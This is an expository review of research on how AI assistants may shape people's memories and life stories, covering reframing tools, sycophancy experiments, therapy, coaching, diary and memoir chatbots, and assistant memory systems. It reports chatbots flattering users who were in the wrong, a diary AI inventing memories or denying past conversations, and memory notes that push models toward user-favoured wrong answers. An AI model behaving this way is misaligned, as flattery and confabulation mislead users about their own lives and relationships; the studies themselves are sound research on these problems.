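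3. Offer another reading. The friend started a new job this week and suggested meeting next Friday, so she may just be tired.

A language model can help with all three steps. It prompts the man for the situation and the thought, picks the distortion that best matches his wording, and generates one or more alternative readings. He can then choose one, edit it or reject them all.

The model has no information about the friend except what he has typed. It can identify "She's sick of me" as having the form of mind reading, but it can't determine whether the thought is true. If she is sick of him, the thought was not distorted, and the alternative reading is comforting but wrong.

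In *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2024), Sharma, Rushton and colleagues tested a tool of this kind in a randomised field study with 15,531 participants on a large mental health website. The tool reduced the intensity of negative emotion for 67% of participants, and 65% said it helped them overcome the negative thought. Teenagers did somewhat worse than adults, and simpler wording helped. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of interest as an early demonstration at scale. These percentages alone don't show how many people would have felt better after just writing the thought down. The researchers also did not test whether people later remembered the situation differently.

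In *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing of Negative Scenarios* (2024), Li, Herderich and Goldenberg found that GPT-4 generally wrote better reappraisals than people did, and that the people's lack of effort did not explain the gap. In *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (2024), Zhan, Zheng and colleagues asked clinical psychologists to judge reappraisals that models wrote in reply to social media posts from people seeking support. They report that even fairly small models did well when given written psychological principles to follow.

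These comparisons measure the quality of a text. A stranger can judge whether "she may just be tired" is kind and clear, but not whether it is plausible, because only the man knows whether his friend tends to cancel when she is tired. High ratings also don't mean that he would still believe the new interpretation a month later. Trials of therapy chatbots are a better guide to lasting changes in mood, though they rarely test memory either.

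### Advice about real quarrels

In cognitive restructuring, users question their first interpretation of an event, whereas a sycophantic assistant confirms it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how this confirmation affects people in conflict with someone they know.

The researchers first tested 11 language models on personal questions and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o, which newer systems have since replaced, so current assistants may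 behave differently.

In the main experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a chatbot that approved of their actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, and the other half talked to one that disapproved. Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales.

The people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right. They were about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot's competence and integrity more, by a little over 0.4 points each. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A company that relied on these ratings would choose the sycophantic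 version, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues describe in their mathematical model.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot. When the team tried out neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The 25% is therefore the gap between approval and disapproval, not the effect of the sycophantic chatbot alone. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people more sure of themselves, the other chatbot may have made them less sure, or both.

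It's also unclear who was right in these quarrels. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and nobody heard the other side. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and for them the sycophantic chatbot gave the more accurate answer. Being less willing to repair a relationship isn't always bad either, since a woman whose partner insults her every evening may already be apologising too much.

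Two further experiments avoid part of this problem. The 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Reading a sycophantic reply increased their sense of being in the right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. According to the paper, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

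The effects were much larger for imagined disputes than for real ones. This is probably because people who imagine a quarrel know only what a short description tells them, so the chatbot's reply makes up much of their information. People in a real dispute also remember the other person and their history together. These memories weaken the effect of the chatbot's judgement but don't eliminate it.

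One of the imagined-dispute experiments told half the participants that the reply came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the adviser more when they were told it was a person, but the sycophantic reply influenced both groups about equally, as the false summary did in the road-sign experiment. It had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective. Participants often called sycophantic chatbots "fair" or "honest", which fits Osler's argument that people mistake an echo of their own account for an independent opinion. Warning people may not reduce this influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study that recruited 2,800 people, reports that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

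The sycophantic chatbot may have had this effect partly because its replies mentioned the other person less often and gave less consideration to how that person might see things. If so, an assistant could have the same effect without flattering anyone, by talking only about the user. For example, the woman with the birthday dinner might discuss how hurt she was with an assistant, without either of them considering why her brother was tired.

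Cheng and colleagues measured judgements, intentions and trust straight after a conversation, but did not test memory. The experiments on mothers suggest that a harsher view of a friend could later change how fondly someone remembers the friendship, but no single study has tested both the change in judgement and the later change in memory.

A longer experiment found that sycophantic AI affected whom people wanted to ask about personal matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people were in one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the fourth used no AI. People usually prefer to take such matters to friends and family rather than AI. This preference, measured as the difference between their inclinations to ask each, was 0.37 points smaller on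 a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19).

The effect was small, but it appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks. It seems to have come mostly from participants feeling understood by the AI and finding the conversations helpful, not from feeling more certain of their own views. The result matters for the retelling loop because friends and relatives might correct a one-sided story. But a change in where people prefer to seek advice doesn't show that anyone stopped talking to their family or that their account of the past changed.

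### Self-descriptions that move towards the chatbot

A chatbot may also affect how people see themselves without giving an opinion about them. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, a 2026 paper at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Li, Song and colleagues tested whether people come to describe their personalities more like the chatbot's. Earlier research had found that people tend to describe themselves more similarly after talking to each other.

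The team recruited 110 Americans online, of whom 92 completed the experiment. Participants rated themselves from 0 to 100% on 20 traits, 12 positive and 8 negative. They then chatted with GPT-4o in its default style. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half chose from impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. After the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, participants rated themselves again.

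To measure the chatbot's "personality", Li and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. They then calculated how far each participant was from the chatbot by adding up the differences on all 20 traits:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} |s_i - a_i|$$

Here *s* is the person's rating of themselves on a trait and *a* is the chatbot's. If a man rates himself 60% on a trait and the chatbot's average is 90%, that trait adds 0.30 to the distance. If he rates himself 65% afterwards, it adds 0.25. The total can range from 0 to 20.

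In the personal group, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, a statistically significant change. In the impersonal group, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not significant. The decrease was significantly larger in the personal group.

The paper reports a *d* of 0.51 for all participants but only 0.22 for the personal group, where the effect was supposedly stronger. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first divides the average change by how much that change varied between people, while the second divides it by how much people's initial distances from the chatbot varied. A fall of 0.36 spread over 20 traits is about 1.8 points per trait on a scale from 0 to 100. People's answers changed by nearly 8 points per trait in either direction between the two questionnaires, so the movement towards the chatbot was a small part of the total change.

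In the personal group, 33 of 46 people (72%) said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues take this to mean that most people were unaware of the chatbot's influence. This is weak evidence that the third test of self-narrative capture was met, because few people would notice a change of two points out of a hundred from any cause, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they would endorse the change.

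The chatbot rarely described anyone's personality. Only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the 20 traits, so direct flattery can't explain much of the effect. But ten minutes of pleasant conversation about their dreams may simply have made people feel a little better about themselves, without their adopting the chatbot's personality. GPT-4o probably rates itself high on positive traits and low on negative ones, so feeling better would also move people's answers closer to the chatbot's. The impersonal group doesn't rule this out, since talking about cats may not have the same effect. A chatbot with a gloomy or irritable style would be a better test, because people who copy it should describe themselves less favourably.

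The experiment had no follow-up and no comparison group that talked to a human or to nobody. The researchers describe the change as short-term. Participants who talked for longer moved more towards the chatbot, but they could choose when to stop after the first five minutes, so those who stayed may have differed in other ways.

People in the personal group also became slightly more similar to each other, with the average distance between any two of them falling by about 5%. But the analysis overstates the statistical certainty because it treats the 1,035 pairs as independent observations when they all come from the same 46 people.

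Rating oneself on a trait scale is also very different from telling one's life story. A woman can rate herself as slightly more cheerful without changing her account of her divorce. Li and colleagues did not ask for life stories or test memories, so their result is at most an early sign that a chatbot's manner can affect how people describe themselves.

### Telling helpful reframing from harmful

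Cognitive restructuring and sycophantic advice can both leave someone feeling better about a bad evening, so you can't tell from mood alone whether reframing was helpful or harmful. An observer could learn more by checking who chose the goal, whether the assistant offered other readings, whether the facts stayed accurate, and whether the person later endorsed the change. The table applies the first three checks to the main studies.

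| Study | What it measured | Who chose the goal | Other readings offered? | Facts checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patihis and colleagues | Memory of feelings; current opinions | The researchers | No, each prompt pointed one way | Only for love reported eight weeks earlier |
| Sharma and colleagues | Mood and negative thoughts | The user, who wanted relief | Yes | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Judgement, intentions and trust | The researchers | Fewer from the sycophantic chatbot | No |
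| Li and colleagues | Self-description | Nobody asked for a change | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A user's first message often shows their goal. A man who opens a restructuring tool is asking for a less painful way to see something. The participants who described a quarrel to Cheng's chatbot had not asked it to convince them that they were right. Many real requests are vaguer. A woman who asks "Why does my brother always do this?" may want to get on better with him or to stop inviting him, and an assistant that doesn't ask which she wants has to choose for her.

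An observer can also count the interpretations an assistant offers, but the count doesn't measure emphasis. The assistant might suggest that her brother was tired, had argued with their father, or was avoiding her. If it covers the first two in half a sentence and spends four paragraphs on the third, she has in practice received one interpretation.

Good advice can fail both of these tests. A friend might tell her bluntly that she is being unfair and should ring her brother. This offers only one reading, which she didn't ask for, yet she may be grateful for it a few days later. Whether the facts are distorted and what she thinks later should therefore count for more.

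To check the facts, someone could ask her to describe the evening once before the conversation and once after it, then compare the two accounts. The comparison has to include details that don't fit the new reading, such as the apology. It should also cover feelings, since the experiments on mothers show that these can shift while the events stay the same. Suppose she texted a friend that night that she was a bit annoyed, and now she remembers being heartbroken. Her story still includes the quiet door, the cake and the apology, but the feeling she describes no longer matches the text. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether the conversation had distorted the feeling or helped her admit to it.

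None of the four studies tested later endorsement. Cheng's participants rated their chatbots right after the conversation, before any of them had spoken to the other person in the quarrel. A better test would show the woman the transcript some weeks later, after she has talked to her brother. She could also write down, before using the assistant, what sort of change she would welcome, so that she doesn't judge the transcript only from her new outlook. If she wrote that she wanted to stop being angry by Christmas, and in January she is angrier but says the assistant opened her eyes, she would have a reason to reread the transcript.

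## Trials of therapy, coaching and journaling chatbots

Companies and researchers have built chatbots for working on personal experience, including therapists, coaches, diaries that reply and assistants that write memoirs. People in trials of these products talk about their own lives rather than a stranger's robbery. The trials found benefits, but most measured how people felt, not how their life stories changed.

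### Therapy

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College had trained on therapy conversations written for the purpose. The researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the other 104 stayed on a waiting list.

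Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. Four weeks later the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and worries about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot. These improvements are a substantial benefit for someone who can't get an appointment with a therapist. People used Therabot for over six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

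*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) compared a therapy app with digital workbooks in a six-week trial of 540 people. Researchers at the company that makes the app ran the trial. Workbooks are a stricter comparison than a waiting list, because people on a waiting list get no attention. People spent more time with the app than with the workbooks, but symptoms improved about equally in both groups.

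Clinicians and researchers also read Therabot's messages after it sent them, a protection most chatbot users lack. They stepped in 15 times over a user's safety and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. A supervisor can recognise medical advice on sight. But if a chatbot tells a woman that her brother never apologised, a supervisor won't notice the error without having read her message from three weeks earlier saying that he did.

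### Coaching

*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) compares two ten-month randomised trials, one of human coaches and one of a coaching chatbot, each with its own control group that received no coaching. Both kinds of coaching helped people get closer to their goals, and by the end the chatbot had done as well as the human coaches. However, nobody was randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot, so the two groups of clients may have differed. The chatbot also predates current language models and did little more than lead people through a structured set of questions.

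Clients judged their own progress, which can mislead because people may misremember where they started. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross had students rate their study skills, then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve their grades, but students who took it later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made it seem that they had improved. Students on the waiting list did not misremember their skills in this way.

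A coaching chatbot could have the same effect. After ten months of working on his confidence, a man might come to remember his earlier self as timid, even though his old colleagues don't remember him that way. His life story would then include a false account of what he was like before the coaching. The coaching trials did not test for this.

### Diaries and shared memories that people write themselves

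Journaling and life-writing systems can select which memories to ask about, prompt for more detail, reword what the person said, and summarise it for later. They differ in how much of the writing they leave to the user.

In DiaryMate, a language model suggests sentences while someone writes a diary entry. The writer can insert, change or ignore them, and so controls the final wording. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) had 24 people use it for ten days and then interviewed them. The variety of suggestions helped participants look at their experiences from several angles. But they also noticed that they were relying on it too much, and they often preferred the emotions in its sentences to their own.

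This suggests that letting people edit the text, the usual safeguard, may not be enough. Someone who has had a vaguely unpleasant day may freely choose the sentence "I felt invisible" because it is better put than anything they had in mind, even though it may not describe the day they had. The study had no comparison group and did not test what anyone later remembered, so it can't show whether the suggested feelings lasted.

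Remini works with two people who share a memory. It is a chatbot that joins a couple, a pair of friends or two relatives in a group chat and replies only when one of them calls on it. Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *REMINI*, describe five phases:

1. Remini asks about hobbies and how the two people met.
2. It invites each of them to write down a happy memory they share, and to read the other's version.
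3. It picks up the moment each person cherished most and asks for details, such as the people, the place and how they felt.
4. It asks what the memory means to them and to their relationship.
5. It summarises the conversation and invites final thoughts.

The two people write the memories, and Remini writes the summary. They can object to the summary in the chat but have no separate way to edit it.

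Jiang and colleagues tested Remini on 48 people in 24 pairs. Half the pairs used it for one session, and the other half used a simpler chatbot that suggested recalling a happy memory and then said little. On a 10-to-50 scale of positive mood, scores rose from 32.7 to 41.6 with Remini and from 31.0 to 35.5 with the simpler chatbot. Remini's users also felt that their emotions matched their partner's more closely, and they found their partner more responsive. Feelings of closeness rose in both groups, with no clear difference between them. Remini's users spent nearly twice as long reminiscing (a median of 57 minutes compared with 30), which may explain part of their better results.

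Remini's users also produced a median of 97.5 details each, compared with 29.5. Several said they had recovered moments they would otherwise have forgotten. Coders counted these details but did not check their accuracy. In the mall experiments, pressing people for detail increased their reports of both real and invented events, so some of the extra details may be guesses. But Remini's users had someone with them who had been at the events they were recalling. One participant said that when one of them forgot something, the other brought it up. That makes Remini safer than a chatbot used alone, though partners can also pass their errors to each other through memory conformity.

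Remini asks only for happy memories, so selection matters here as well. One person who used the simpler chatbot said that a trip had involved some difficulties, but that they didn't want to share those with a third party, even a chatbot: "I'll focus on the positive things, and that made me happy." This is fine for an evening's entertainment, but after a year of it a couple might have an unusually positive view of their relationship, even though every memory they shared could be accurate.

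### A system that writes the autobiography

*StorySage*, built at Stanford University, writes the text itself. It divides the work among five programs that all run on a language model (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025). An Interviewer asks questions, and a Session Scribe splits the answers into separate memories, labels each with details such as date, place and people, and stores them. A Planner then groups the memories, a Section Writer turns them into chapters, and a Session Coordinator prepares questions for the next session. Users can skip questions, choose topics and edit the text after every session.

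In a study with 28 people, half used StorySage and half first used a simpler system that offered no editing. Each person had two 15-minute interviews. StorySage's users were more satisfied, found the conversation more natural and felt more in control. Their autobiographies averaged 1,064 words and covered 33 memories, compared with 557 words and 14 memories for the simpler system. One woman said StorySage had written a better biography of her than she could have written herself. Producing these accounts from half an hour of talking is a considerable achievement, because many people want to leave an account of their lives but never manage to write one.

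Talaei and colleagues measured accuracy, which few such studies do. They had a language model play four real people, based on their Wikipedia biographies, over ten long sessions. Another model then checked what share of the claims in each autobiography was supported by the simulated person's answers. The share was 99.3% when StorySage ran on GPT-4o, the model it later used with real users. Those users also rated their texts as accurate, with no significant difference between the two systems.

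The test compares the text only with what the person said, so it would pass a false memory that the person supplied. Omissions can also go undetected. Talaei and colleagues report that StorySage's text covered 96% of the memories that the Session Scribe had stored. If the Scribe never stored the brother's apology, the text could leave it out and still score 100%.

Real users also noticed that the text sometimes described their memories with emotions and adjectives they had never expressed, a problem the simulations had missed. Talaei and colleagues call this "semantic hallucination" and attribute it to GPT-4o's training, which they think favours a positive tone. If a man says that his family moved to Leeds when he was nine, and the text calls the move a thrilling new start, the facts are still correct but the software has added the meaning. He can delete the phrase, but probably won't if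 he finds it well written. The study ended the same day, so nobody knows whether users later remembered their lives more positively.

### A diary that keeps its own notes

In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) ran an AI diary called Luke with 40 people for four months, for a total of 1,872 sessions. Users wrote about whatever they liked, and Luke, which used GPT-4.1-mini, replied briefly, as a friend would.

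After each session the model wrote three summaries. Before they next wrote, users could read two of them on a screen, a sentence about the day and a monthly summary of up to 100 words. The third, a running summary of up to 150 words, went to the model as a record of what had happened so far. Users could not review this third summary, which shaped Luke's replies, and in the retelling loop a person can correct the stored version only if they see it.

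The instructions for the running summary also prohibited the model from contradicting earlier information. This keeps the notes consistent, but it could also preserve a mistake. Suppose the first summary records that the brother walked out of the dinner, and a week later the woman writes that he was ill and had said so. A model that follows the instruction strictly might keep "walked out" and omit the illness. Sumida and colleagues did not test for this, but they found that the summaries kept the gist of earlier conversations and lost most of the details.

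To test whether users were happier when Luke remembered more, they randomly assigned each session to one of seven memory set-ups, ranging from the summary alone to the user's entire conversation history. Accuracy on standard recall tests ranged from 20% to 70% across the set-ups, but user satisfaction hardly changed. Every set-up included the summary, so this doesn't show that users would have been content with no memory at all. But a company that tracked only satisfaction could have switched from the most accurate set-up to the least accurate without noticing.

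Sumida and colleagues then took 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation and had the model reply again with the full conversation history. In 17 replies (23.6%), it presented made-up details as memories. Only two replies included an honest statement that it didn't remember. The same model correctly answered 79% of direct questions about the same conversations, so it usually had the information but failed to use it.

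Such moments were rare, and Luke did better when it brought up the past unprompted. Of 70 such references, another model judged 46 fully supported by earlier summaries, 21 partly supported and three invented. The made-up replies also came from a small model. GPT-5.5 was more than twice as likely as the small model to show that it remembered the topic when it had only the summary, although its rate of invention may not have fallen by a similar amount.

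Luke could also wrongly deny that a conversation had taken place. When one user asked whether it remembered their talk about Brittany, it replied that they hadn't discussed Brittany yet. Most people would dismiss this as a software fault, but a user who already doubts their memory might believe Luke.

### Memoirs for people losing their memory

People with dementia have the most to gain from help with their life stories. They may still remember a wedding or a first job but be unable to put the events in order, and once they can't tell the story, their families may lose it too.

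Meng, Que and colleagues (*Personalized Intelligent Chatbot Based on AI-Generated Content Assists Memoir Writing*, 2026) tested a talking device for memoir writing on 20 people in China, aged 67 to 80, with mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Before the session, researchers interviewed each person and relatives filled in a questionnaire. The device could draw on a life event only after a caregiver had confirmed it. People who scored 20 or more on a standard 30-point test of mental function got open questions. Those who scored lower got yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and the device did more of the storytelling.

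Ten people used the device for ten minutes. The other ten got the same number of prompts without the personal content. Researchers matched the two groups but did not randomise them. Positive mood rose by 1.8 points in the device group, on a scale from 10 to 50, and negative mood fell by 3.7. Neither changed significantly in the comparison group. Psychiatrists who didn't know who had used the device rated its users' stories 2.95 out of 5, up slightly from 2.78 before. The researchers had removed the AI's text, so the improvement was in what people said themselves.

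The users liked being able to talk without anybody interrupting or losing patience. One valued the idea of leaving something for later generations. Longer use may also help. Meng and colleagues cite a study in which 80 people with dementia received regular AI phone calls for seven months, and their depression and memory scores improved.

The device reworded what people said. Most of the ten felt that the story was still theirs, but two had reservations about the wording and wanted a chance to check or revise it. Meng and colleagues caution that the device's very high usability ratings may reflect the tendency of older people with cognitive impairment to agree with questionnaire statements. The same tendency could affect the memoir. If the device asks "Was your sister at the wedding?", a person who isn't sure may say yes, which puts the sister in the story. The people with the lowest scores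 got the most yes-or-no questions.

An invented detail is harder to catch here than in other people's stories. The person can't reliably compare it with their own memory, and may forget by the next day that they told it differently. The people who were at the wedding may have died. A caregiver can confirm that there was a wedding, but a daughter born five years later knows the details only from family stories. If she is wrong, her mistake enters the memoir as a confirmed fact, with the same authority that a relative's word had in the mall experiments.

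A false detail may do no harm. A woman of 79 might enjoy hearing that the band played a waltz at her wedding, when it really played a foxtrot. She makes no decisions based on this detail, and she still remembers that she was young, loved and good at dancing. Correcting her could upset her for no benefit, which is why many carers let such mistakes pass. The false detail may even help her remember the true parts of the story.

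This depends on what the detail is about. If the device invents a theft by her son, she may become afraid of him or change her will. A pleasant invention can also matter later, when her grandchildren read the memoir as a record. Meng and colleagues' system sensibly keeps a database that marks which passages the person spoke, which the system reworded, and which it generated from confirmed events. With those labels, a family could let her enjoy the waltz and still know where it came from.

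### What the trials leave out

A study could help detect distortion by checking accuracy, comparing a person's first and last tellings of the same event (drift), or establishing who supplied the words and ideas (authorship).

| System | Accuracy | Drift | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | No | No | No |
| Coaching chatbot | No | No | No |
| DiaryMate | No | No | Discussed in interviews |
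| Remini | No, details only counted | No | No |
| StorySage | Yes, against what people said | No | Users rated their control over the writing |
| Memoir device | Not as an outcome; caregivers confirmed events | No | Source of each passage recorded |
| AI diary (Luke) | Yes, against earlier conversations | No | No |

None of the trials in the table measured drift, and both accuracy checks tested the software's output, not the person's memory. The omission is understandable, because the researchers set out to treat depression or help people write, but it limits what we can learn from the good results. On a depression questionnaire, people report how often they have felt down in the past two weeks. The trial would record the same success whether the woman's score improved because she remembered her brother's apology and rang him, or because she decided that he had always been the problem and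 stopped inviting him.

A bad result for wellbeing would not show distortion either. Someone who finally admits that their marriage was unhappy may feel worse for months, even though their story is more accurate than before.

### A trial of narrative drift

The missing trial is not hard to describe. Conway and Ross used its basic design in their study-skills experiment. A version for assistants could run as follows:

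1. Each participant writes an account of three recent events that still bother them, including what happened, how they felt and what it means. They also describe themselves and the people involved. For at least one event they hand over some independent evidence, such as messages from that evening.
2. The researchers randomly assign them to discuss the events for two months with an ordinary assistant that has stored memory, with the same assistant without stored memory, with a trained human listener, or with nobody, by writing in a private diary.
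3. Six months after the last session, participants tell the three stories again without seeing their first accounts or the transcripts.
4. Coders who don't know who was in which group mark every detail, feeling and interpretation as kept, dropped, changed or added. They compare the changes with the independent evidence, and search the transcripts for who first mentioned each addition.
5. Participants read both accounts and the transcripts, and say which changes they accept.

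The diary group is essential because people's stories about their lives drift even without an assistant. Comparison with the human listener shows whether an assistant's effect differs from that of a sympathetic friend. The last step applies the third test of self-narrative capture.

An idea appearing in the transcript first doesn't prove that the assistant caused it, since the person might have reached it alone. To test this, the researchers could have the assistant prepare two plausible interpretations at certain points and show one at random. For the woman, these might be "he was tired" and "he avoids conflict". If people later adopt the interpretation they saw much more often than the one they didn't, the assistant influenced them. This method doesn't require planting falsehoods, so it raises fewer ethical problems than the mall experiments.

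The trial would have to be large. Suppose that after six months, 20% of people who keep a private diary have dropped a softening detail like the apology, and that an assistant raises this to 30%. The researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Remini's trial had 48 people in all, and StorySage's had 28.

Writing the first account would also make people rehearse the event and remember it more fully, so the trial would probably underestimate how much memories drift in ordinary life. Messages and photographs from before the trial would help, because participants produced them without knowing that anyone would compare them with later accounts.

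Researchers could start more easily with existing data. Sumida and colleagues have released the conversations from their four-month diary study, in which users often returned to the same subjects. Researchers could look for events that people described more than once and check whether the later descriptions had become more like Luke's summaries. Everyone in that study used Luke, so there would be no comparison group without an assistant.

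## Chat logs and stored memories from deployed systems

Outside of trials, people also talk about their lives to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can study logs of these conversations and the notes that an assistant saves about its users.

### How much of the use is personal

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted ChatGPT messages by topic. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play, according to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 48 million messages.

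These figures contradict a popular claim that therapy and companionship are the main use of generative AI. One of the researchers explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that the claim comes from an analysis of posts on forums such as Reddit, not from chat logs. People probably post more about AI helping them through a divorce than about AI fixing their spelling.

The figure also depends on the categories. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same research, puts 11% of use under "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. If a woman asks for help wording a message to her brother, her request may count as writing, although she is also deciding how to describe their quarrel.

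More recent studies suggest that personal use is growing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study despite its title, found that personal conversations made up 55% (Nigeria) to 64% (Brazil) of use in four countries, and that the share was rising in all four. "Personal" here means anything other than work or coursework. Health was the largest topic, though self-reflection was prominent in Brazil. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that self-expression became much more visible in 2025, and that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tended to be longer than those about tasks such as translation.

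*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) looked at how people treat the assistant. They used it as a companion less often than in other roles, but companion use gradually increased. Of the companion conversations, 43.3% were role-play and 24.3% concerned mental health.

### How an assistant's memory works

A language model does not by itself remember earlier conversations, so companies add a separate memory system. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe the usual parts. The woman whose brother left the birthday dinner early told her assistant that he apologised the next morning, and the apology can get lost at any of four steps:

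1. *Extraction.* A language model picks out whatever seems likely to be useful later. She wrote twenty messages about the dinner and mentioned the apology in one. If the model treats it as a passing detail, it saves nothing about it.
2. *Compression.* The model turns what it picked out into a short note, such as "User is upset that her brother left their father's birthday dinner early." Even if it picked out the apology in the first step, it may leave it out of the sentence.
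3. *Retrieval.* At Christmas she complains that her brother arrived late. The system compares her message with its notes and fetches the most similar ones. Suppose the apology has its own note, "User's brother sent a message saying sorry." The note about the dinner also mentions a family occasion and bad timing, so it may rank higher, and the system may not fetch the apology.
4. *Insertion.* The system adds the notes it fetched to the prompt, the text that the model receives before it replies. The model now has the notes but not the original conversation, so it can't tell that anything is missing. Even if it receives the note about the apology, it may not use it.

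In tests by Bensal and colleagues, the commercial memory system Mem0 returned all its notes without searching, but it had saved very little. From simulated conversations of up to eight messages, it kept an average of 1.3 notes totaling 47 tokens, or a sentence or two.

None of these steps inherently favours a grievance. A memory system could just as easily keep the apology and leave out her anger, and the assistant's replies would then be too optimistic about her brother.

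### An audit of real ChatGPT memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* studied chat histories donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had obtained them using their rights under European data protection law. ChatGPT had stored a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of the users. The study found that ChatGPT initiated nearly all of these memories, and that only 25 people had asked it to save one. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the finding.

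The researchers used GPT-4o to label the notes, and it classified 52% as containing something about a person's state of mind. Of these, 73% recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% recorded emotions, so many were less intimate than "state of mind" suggests. But some were the kind of statement people build a self-narrative from. One described a user's "fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions", and another recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

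OpenAI's policy is to save information that will be useful in later conversations and leave out short-lived facts. This is sensible for most purposes, but it could mean that a brother's apology is left out as short-lived while "User has a difficult relationship with her brother" is kept for years as useful background. The policy also excludes sensitive information such as health unless the user asks to have it saved, yet 35% of participants had health information in their notes.

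The researchers then checked the notes against what users had written. On average, 84% of the words in a note appeared in the user's history, and 47% appeared in the message that triggered the note. GPT-4o also rated whether the notes followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences. It rated the remaining 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Some notes with low ratings may have been correct, because GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded.

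So ChatGPT seldom made things up about these users. But these checks, like StorySage's accuracy test, could miss omissions, so a note that left out the brother's apology could still get a perfect score.

The 84% figure is also partly circular because the history included earlier notes as well as users' messages, so a mistaken note could count as support for a later one. The researchers suggest that earlier notes may influence new ones. If they do, part of the retelling loop could run inside the software without the person repeating anything.

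### Notes that leave out the assistant's objections

Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested how such notes affect later answers. They had language models write a conversation for each of 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral choices. In each conversation, a simulated user expressed a misconception, or a moral rule that would justify the wrong choice. Other models then answered the original question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with only a memory system's notes on it.

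The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if the model had been right without any history but switched to the wrong answer that the user favoured. These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

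Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate on moral choices rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. All five models tested became more sycophantic with notes.

The main reason seems to be that the notes recorded the user's opinion but left out the assistant's reply. Mem0's rate was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistaken moral view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep keeps more of the assistant's side, and criticism reduced its rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the simulated user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, so a correction reached the notes if the user agreed with it.

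The team tried three remedies on Mem0, which started from a rate of 41.0% on moral choices:

- Warning the model that the notes might contain opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5%.
- Giving the memory system the assistant's messages labelled as the user's reduced it to 20.3%.
- Replacing the notes with a prose summary of what each side had said reduced it to 12.8%.

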